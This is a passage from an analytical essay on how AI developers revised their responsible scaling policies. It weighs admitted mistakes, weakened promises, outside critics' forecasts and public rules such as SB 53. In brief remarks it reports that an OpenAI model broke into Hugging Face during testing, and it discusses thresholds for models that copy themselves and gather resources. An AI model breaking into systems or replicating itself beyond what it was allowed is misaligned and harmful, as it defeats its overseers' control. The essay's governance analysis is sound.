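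Tightening a rule is also evidence of misjudgment, because commercial pressure seldom causes it. With the same numbers, a tightened rule raises the probability of misjudgment from 50% to 75%, or 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10). Google DeepMind's higher security standard may therefore be better evidence of an earlier mistake than many of the loosened rules, even though the company never openly admitted one. OpenAI's stricter monitoring is harder to interpret, because the break-in at Hugging Face put pressure on the company to tighten it.

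The two explanations can both be true, although the example presents them as alternatives. Karnofsky thought the promise to pause was badly designed, and keeping it could also have been extremely expensive.

### Admissions that serve the company

The calculation assumed that a company under pressure would invent or exaggerate a mistake only 5% of the time. If the rate is 20%, an admission raises the probability of misjudgment only from 44% to 54%. An admission's value as evidence therefore depends heavily on whether it helped the company.

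OpenAI gained little by saying that it had underestimated its own model. But Anthropic's complaint that the thresholds were ambiguous supported its case for withdrawing the promise to pause, and OpenAI's concession that its wording was ambiguous was also its defense against the Midas Project.

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed more than their admitted faults explain. OpenAI admitted that its way of rating safeguards was flawed, which explains the new method but not the vaguer standard for passing. Anthropic had difficulty judging whether a model had reached its entry-level researcher threshold, which explains why it dropped the threshold. It doesn't explain why Anthropic also dropped the affirmative case for safety, which it could have attached to a threshold that was easier to judge.

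Readers can make this comparison only if they know everything that changed. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long by Zhu's count, but it did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 changes, and it did not mention 27 of them even in general terms. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. GovAI also found no explanation for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI's twelve-item log omitted a new footnote under which models derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

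Across the eight revisions that came with any explanation, including some by other companies, Zhu found that companies had failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If a vague mention counts as an announcement, those figures fall to 33% and 30%. So companies mention the general area of a change about equally often either way, but they are less likely to state its direction when they have weakened a promise. This may not be deliberate, because the people who write these accounts may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

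### Whether revision shows learning

The companies could reply that the revisions reflect lessons they could learn only by trying to follow the rules. That is true of some lessons. Anthropic could not easily have found out how burdensome thresholds affect the people judging a model until a model came close to one. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it wrote a report on its safeguards. It found that writing the report helped its staff understand the risks, and it later made broader risk reports a regular requirement. GovAI considers these reports a meaningful improvement and thinks the industry should not settle on one approach too early.

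Developers could have learned other lessons without two years of experience, including that a persistent user can get past a refusal, that a model on the threshold may fail a test with only five tasks, and that competitors might not pause.

If the companies are learning, their later rules should also avoid the faults of the earlier ones. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In its February 2026 revision, it complained that its old thresholds were ambiguous, but introduced a threshold for AI research that it had to clarify less than six weeks later. It did better with its dated goals. Before setting them, according to Karnofsky, it asked who would have to do the work and whether they thought they could. OpenAI improved its method of judging safeguards but left its Critical standard unwritten.

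Learning also doesn't easily explain why most changes weaken a promise. As it learns, a company with an unbiased view of the future should find some of its rules too strict and others too lax. If it could predict in 2023 that it would want looser rules in 2025, it should have written them that way from the start.

At least part of this pattern has an innocent explanation. When nobody knows what is safe, a company may reasonably start with a very strict rule and relax it as evidence comes in, as Anthropic may have done with autonomous replication. But readers need to know that such a rule is provisional, and a promise to pause, printed in bold type, makes it look fixed.

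A less innocent explanation is that the promises were time-inconsistent, which is economists' term for a promise whose maker can foresee not wanting to keep it when the time comes. A promise to pause is a good example, because keeping it requires little sacrifice while the models are harmless and a great deal once a valuable model is ready. Such a promise is meant to bind the company when its preferences change, so a later preference for a looser rule isn't enough to show that the company has learned something.

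Stelling and colleagues argue that when a company changes its policy without giving reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has adapted the policy or weakened it. They conclude that current policies work better as tools for the companies' own experiments than for holding the companies to account. The reply that revisions reflect learning is much stronger if a policy is an experiment, which people expect to change, than if it is a promise that employees, governments and the public have relied on.

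### Why the most open company looks worst

Five of the eight cases concern Anthropic, but this doesn't show that it judged worse than the others. It has published more versions of its policy than its competitors have (Zhu found nine by Anthropic, four by Google DeepMind and two by OpenAI), and its first policy contained 73 promises, compared with 41 in OpenAI's, so it had more to get wrong. Anthropic and Karnofsky also disclosed more about what had gone wrong.

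In the revisions that Zhu traced, Anthropic clearly announced 39 of its 103 weakenings, or 38%, and OpenAI announced 11 of 30, or 37%. Google DeepMind announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings, so a reader who relied only on its own accounts would conclude that it had hardly weakened anything. Elon Musk's xAI revised its policy four times without publishing any explanation, so a count of admitted faults would find none there.

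A company with soft rules, like many of Google DeepMind's, also has fewer failures to admit. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's second version calls for tests of a small minority of AI risks and strictly requires none. This is a severe reading, since OpenAI did promise to halt development at the Critical level.

A company that has admitted no fault may have kept its promises, but it may also have hidden a lapse, failed to notice one, or written a rule too loose to break. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that public information still left it highly uncertain what companies had done to fulfill their 2023 pledges, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them.

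Anthropic has the most recorded faults, but it also had the most complete set of promises. Its policy scored highest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, though with only 34%. This suggests that Anthropic's list of faults is long partly because it attempted more, but the score doesn't show that it kept its promises.

Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change to a promise and say whether it strengthens or weakens the promise. Anthropic's marked-up copies come close to this. The copy for version 3.1 showed all five material changes, two of which the company's written summaries left unclear, but it did not always make clear whether a change strengthened or weakened the promise. California already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but a company can justify a revision without listing what it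 changed. Companies did not clearly announce 60% of changes before that law took effect in January 2026 and 67% afterward. Three revisions before that date and five after it are too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign yet that it has helped.

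## Whether outsiders foresaw the faults or wrote more workable rules

If nobody could have foreseen a fault in a scaling policy, the fault is weak evidence against AI developers in particular. It counts against them mainly if people without their experience foresaw it or could have written a better rule. Writing a better rule is harder, because a critic can see that a rule will fail without knowing how to fix it. A critic who lists every possible weakness will also be right about some of them by luck.

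### Where the idea came from

The idea of scaling policies came partly from outside the companies. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed it in 2023 with Karnofsky, who did not yet work at Anthropic. Anthropic published its policy that September and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired it.

A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five things a developer should state in a good policy: which observations would make further scaling unsafe, which protections it relies on, how it will test for early warnings, whether it will pause if protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check all this. The companies' policies include most of these in some form, so METR shares responsibility for some of the policies' faults.

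The clearest example is autonomous replication. METR used it as one of two illustrations and wrote that a model able to copy itself and gather resources would need very good security. METR worried about computer worms that could grow to millions of copies. ARC Evals also helped Anthropic design its tests for this ability. All three companies later stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. If the threshold was a mistake, outsiders made it too, although METR had called its illustrations best guesses.

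Some of the outsiders also had ties to AI developers. METR credits much of the idea's content and design to Paul Christiano, who had earlier led research on aligning language models at OpenAI. Karnofsky disclosed in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president.

METR foresaw some of the problems. It warned that there might be no way to build tests that catch danger early without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month later it edited the paragraph that said so, because readers feared METR was offering scaling policies as a substitute for regulation.

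But METR expected too much from tests. A company using METR's proposed escape clause would have to declare that the risks were immediate, which it could honestly do only with evidence of immediate danger. Karnofsky now thinks this language relied on overestimates of what tests would reveal and how willing governments would be to act. Neither METR's expertise in testing models nor Anthropic's experience training them prevented the mistake.

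### Who was supposed to object

Karnofsky has given three reasons for promoting targets he could not vouch for. He assumed that the companies "knew better than I did what was achievable" and would push back. He thought that some goals that looked impossible might prove possible. Even when a goal seemed clearly out of reach, he wanted people to agree that it was desirable, start working toward it and eventually "figure something out".

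The first reason depends on the very claim about builders' knowledge that the revisions call into question. Anthropic could have removed any rule it couldn't follow, but it adopted the targets. Either its staff didn't know the targets were unrealistic, in which case their experience had not given them the knowledge Karnofsky assumed they had, or they knew and went ahead anyway. Going ahead knowingly would not necessarily have been dishonest, because Anthropic expected to make corrections and may have hoped to drop whatever proved impossible.

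Because of his second and third reasons, Karnofsky would have supported some targets even if he had been sure that no company could reach them. Anthropic therefore couldn't treat the proposal as evidence that anyone had checked whether it was feasible. Karnofsky relied on the companies to know what they could build, and Anthropic relied partly on ARC Evals, whose expertise in assessing risk it called "instrumental". It seems that nobody was responsible for checking whether companies could do what safety required.

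### What the critics wrote in 2023 and 2024

Simeon Campos, who founded SaferAI and was then working on AI standards, published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* in October 2023. It compares the five parts of a scaling policy listed by METR with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any industry. Campos found three main failures: thresholds without probabilities, no systematic search for risks, and the escape clause, which he called the "white knight clause" because a company would use it to race ahead as the responsible developer.

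That autumn Habryka debated the policies with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*. In December Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's policy almost clause by clause in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Stein-Perlman reviewed Google DeepMind's first version in May 2024 in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, and briefly assessed the other companies. The table scores some of their claims whose outcomes are fairly clear.

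| Critic | Claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos | Clauses about competitors would undermine the commitments, because every company thinks it is the responsible one | By April 2025, all three companies had made some safeguards depend on competitors | Right |
| Campos | Companies would probably not raise their ambitions from version to version | About 83% of the changes to existing promises in Zhu's count weakened them | Right |
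| Habryka and Greenblatt | Anthropic was about 60% likely to spell out ASL-4 tests and safeguards | It added some thresholds but never defined the safeguards in detail | Too hopeful |
| Mowshowitz | Anthropic's assumptions about its safety margin were "far too strong" | Ten months later, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't predict the margin with confidence | Right |
| Mowshowitz | Running the tests could itself become dangerous | An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026 | Right |
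| Mowshowitz | Anthropic's commitments to delay releases were hard ones "with teeth" | Anthropic withdrew its general promise to delay in 2026 | Wrong |
| Stein-Perlman | Google DeepMind had not promised to publish test results | Its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro broke no rule in its framework | Right |
| Stein-Perlman | OpenAI's thresholds were much too high, and its rules neglected internal use | OpenAI had not rated the models in the Hugging Face incident Critical, and was using them internally | Right |
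| Stein-Perlman | Anthropic's policy was promising, despite its missing ASL-4 rules | Anthropic never completed those rules | Too hopeful |

Some of these scores overstate how well the critics foresaw the faults. Campos was right that the commitments would give way to competition, but Anthropic withdrew its promise by amending the policy, without using the clause he criticized. Mowshowitz distrusted the safety margin partly because he thought a model's abilities might jump between tests, but Anthropic reported fairly smooth improvement.

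The 60% forecast was also narrower than it looks in the table, because it applied only if no model triggered ASL-3 within two years. Anthropic activated ASL-3 after about 19 months, so strictly the forecast can't be scored. But Habryka and Greenblatt had started from the broader question of whether Anthropic would do the work before it reached ASL-3, and it mostly didn't. In a later review of the conversation, Greenblatt wished he had said that companies probably wouldn't pause unilaterally. He thought he would have agreed with this in 2023, but he didn't publish it as a forecast, so it can't be credited to him.

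Campos reported more alarming forecasts from some forecasters and safety researchers, whom he had asked how likely an ASL-3 model was to cause human extinction in a given year. Several answers were above 1%, and the highest was 5%. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025. Even if the true risk were 5% a year, humanity would have had about a 93% chance of surviving the first year and a half (0.95^1.5), so our survival is very weak evidence against that estimate. The estimate still looks too high to methodical reviewers such as METR. METR found the risk from automated research very low for one of these models, though that is only one route to catastrophe.

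Mowshowitz's most impressive forecast was a passing remark, so it isn't in the table. He feared that Anthropic's freedom to set aside a test as too cautious would make alarms too easy to dismiss, but he added that if a company can't cancel an alarm, "people will try to avoid ringing it". More than two years later, Karnofsky described feeling that pressure inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz described the problem first, even though people who work at a company should be better than a commentator at foreseeing how its rules will affect its staff.

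In one case, an insider and an outsider also disagreed directly. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero. The delay in November doesn't support Hubinger's prediction, because no commitment forced it.

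Most of the successful predictions were that companies would do less than readers hoped. A cynic who knew nothing about AI and expected every promise to weaken would also have scored well, so the critics' record is less impressive as evidence of expertise. This doesn't help the insiders much, since they could have used the same simple rule.

Some insiders' caution looks justified in hindsight. A Google DeepMind employee replied to Stein-Perlman that the company preferred to try its framework first and then fix any problems, because the science was still early. Stein-Perlman thought the company deserved little credit without commitments. The gaps he named were real, but Google DeepMind later had less to retract than Anthropic. Amodei was similarly modest at the British summit in 2023, calling Anthropic's policy "almost certainly imperfect in a bunch of ways". He was right, but he did not specify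 which parts readers should distrust.

### Whether the critics had better rules

Campos wanted companies to state how much risk they would accept, for example a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, and then show that they were below that level. He took the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where the American regulator requires reactor designs with an expected rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have called a model "unlikely" to survive in the wild without saying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

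It would also have been very hard to use. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of parts. If a pump fails one time in 100 and its backup independently does the same, both fail one time in 10,000. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model's dangerous abilities. Campos replies that the nuclear industry began making such estimates in the 1970s, when it understood severe accidents poorly, and became more careful by practicing. This is a good reason to make the estimates but a weaker one to let a pause depend on them. Anthropic's sixfold margin was also a precise number that nobody could check.

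Campos's other proposal looks much better today. He suggested that companies call their policies voluntary commitments, state that these might not be enough, and separately publish the measures they thought would be enough. They could then promise to adopt those measures if every other large developer did so under reliable enforcement. Anthropic adopted a similar structure 28 months later, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and made some duties depend on competitors. Karnofsky presented the separation as a lesson from experience. Anthropic may have needed that experience to accept the idea, but Campos, an outsider, had already proposed it.

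Other critics had useful ideas about who should decide. Mowshowitz wanted outside oversight when a company weakens a commitment, but saw no need for it when it strengthens one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that the companies' policies lacked independent risk assessment. Greenblatt later suggested that a third party review a company's internal evidence and publicly state how large the risk is, an idea he credited mostly to others. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports took roughly this form, so the idea is workable at least when the company cooperates.

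None of these proposals requires measuring dangerous abilities better than the companies could, and the critics had little to offer on that problem. Stein-Perlman defended Anthropic's first policy in 2023 because he doubted that he or anyone else could write much better commitments. This fits the gap Stelling and colleagues found between governance and risk analysis.

Outsiders have had trouble even judging the policies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes six grades of quality but acknowledges that graders may struggle to tell them apart and that it gives equal weight to criteria that differ in importance. Outsiders criticize the companies' thresholds for the same kinds of vagueness.

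### Rules written by public bodies

Governments first had the simpler problem of deciding which models their rules should cover. They mostly based this on the number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model.

| Rule | Trigger | Record |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement a year later |
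| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | The use, whatever the model's size | The EU postponed duties due in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for companies above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |

These thresholds are more workable than many of the companies' thresholds. A developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take, and nobody has to decide what "significantly help" means. But the number of operations is a poor guide to danger, and it gets worse as algorithms improve. At the pace in Anthropic's example, a threefold gain each year, algorithms become 27 times as efficient in three years. A developer could then match a 2023 model that took 10²⁶ operations with only 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both the American and the European thresholds.

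The companies handled this better by scheduling their tests according to effective compute, which adjusts for improvements in algorithms. Here the builders' knowledge did improve a rule. The public rule is cruder but easier to enforce, because an inspector can count operations from records of chips and running time, whereas adjusting for algorithms means relying on the developer to estimate how much they have improved.

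Policymakers also allowed for the possibility that their numbers were wrong. The executive order told the Commerce Department to update its threshold. The EU's law allows the European Commission to change the number or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a developer may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. Readers therefore knew from the start that the thresholds were provisional, but it was much less clear that Anthropic's promise to pause was too.

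A new president revoked the executive order for political reasons, probably before any released model had crossed its main threshold, so the revocation is little evidence about whether the order was well drafted. The revocation does show that public rules can also disappear when the politics change, so moving a promise from a company to a government doesn't guarantee that it will last.

The EU's postponement looks more like a drafting failure. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake when it made a halt depend on a safeguards standard it had not written. The EU's delayed duties concern ordinary uses of AI more than catastrophic risk, so the delay reflects lawmakers' planning rather than their understanding of frontier models.

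SB 53 leaves the hardest part of the problem to the companies, which decide in their own frameworks what level of ability is dangerous and what safeguards it requires. The law therefore can't set a bad capability threshold itself, but it can give legal force to a company's bad threshold, as in the dispute over OpenAI's ambiguous rule for GPT-5.3-Codex. The law is also too new to show whether it will need many revisions.

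Governments had borrowed from the companies even before these laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish safety policies of this kind, and METR reports that four more joined later. About half had published one by the February 2025 deadline. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, so at most 60% of the twenty companies had kept the promise. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* had already identified one weakness in the arrangement, that hardly anyone checked what was in the existing policies or whether companies followed them.

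METR predicted in 2023 that outsiders would probably seek higher standards than developers had set for themselves. Critics did seek higher standards, but SB 53 mostly requires what leading developers already did voluntarily. Karnofsky thinks such laws are much easier to pass, and he knew of no law close to passing that would require a pause or specific ambitious safeguards. Public bodies have mostly not tried to write better rules about dangerous abilities, so they have not shown that they can.

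### Experience and foresight

Experience building models did not help people predict whether companies would keep their promises. Campos, Mowshowitz and Habryka, who did not train frontier models, expected the policies to be weaker than they looked. Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, expected its promise to pause to matter more than it did. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a policy like Anthropic's would create urgency around protections and make a pause more likely if they weren't ready. He was right about the urgency, at least for jailbreaks, but Anthropic withdrew the promise before it led to a pause.

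Experience seems to have helped more with technical drafting, such as the rules on effective compute. It did not give either group a reliable way to tell when a model becomes dangerous. These comparisons cover only a few people and their public statements. Some insiders may have had doubts that they couldn't publish, in which case they foresaw the faults but didn't get the rules to address them.
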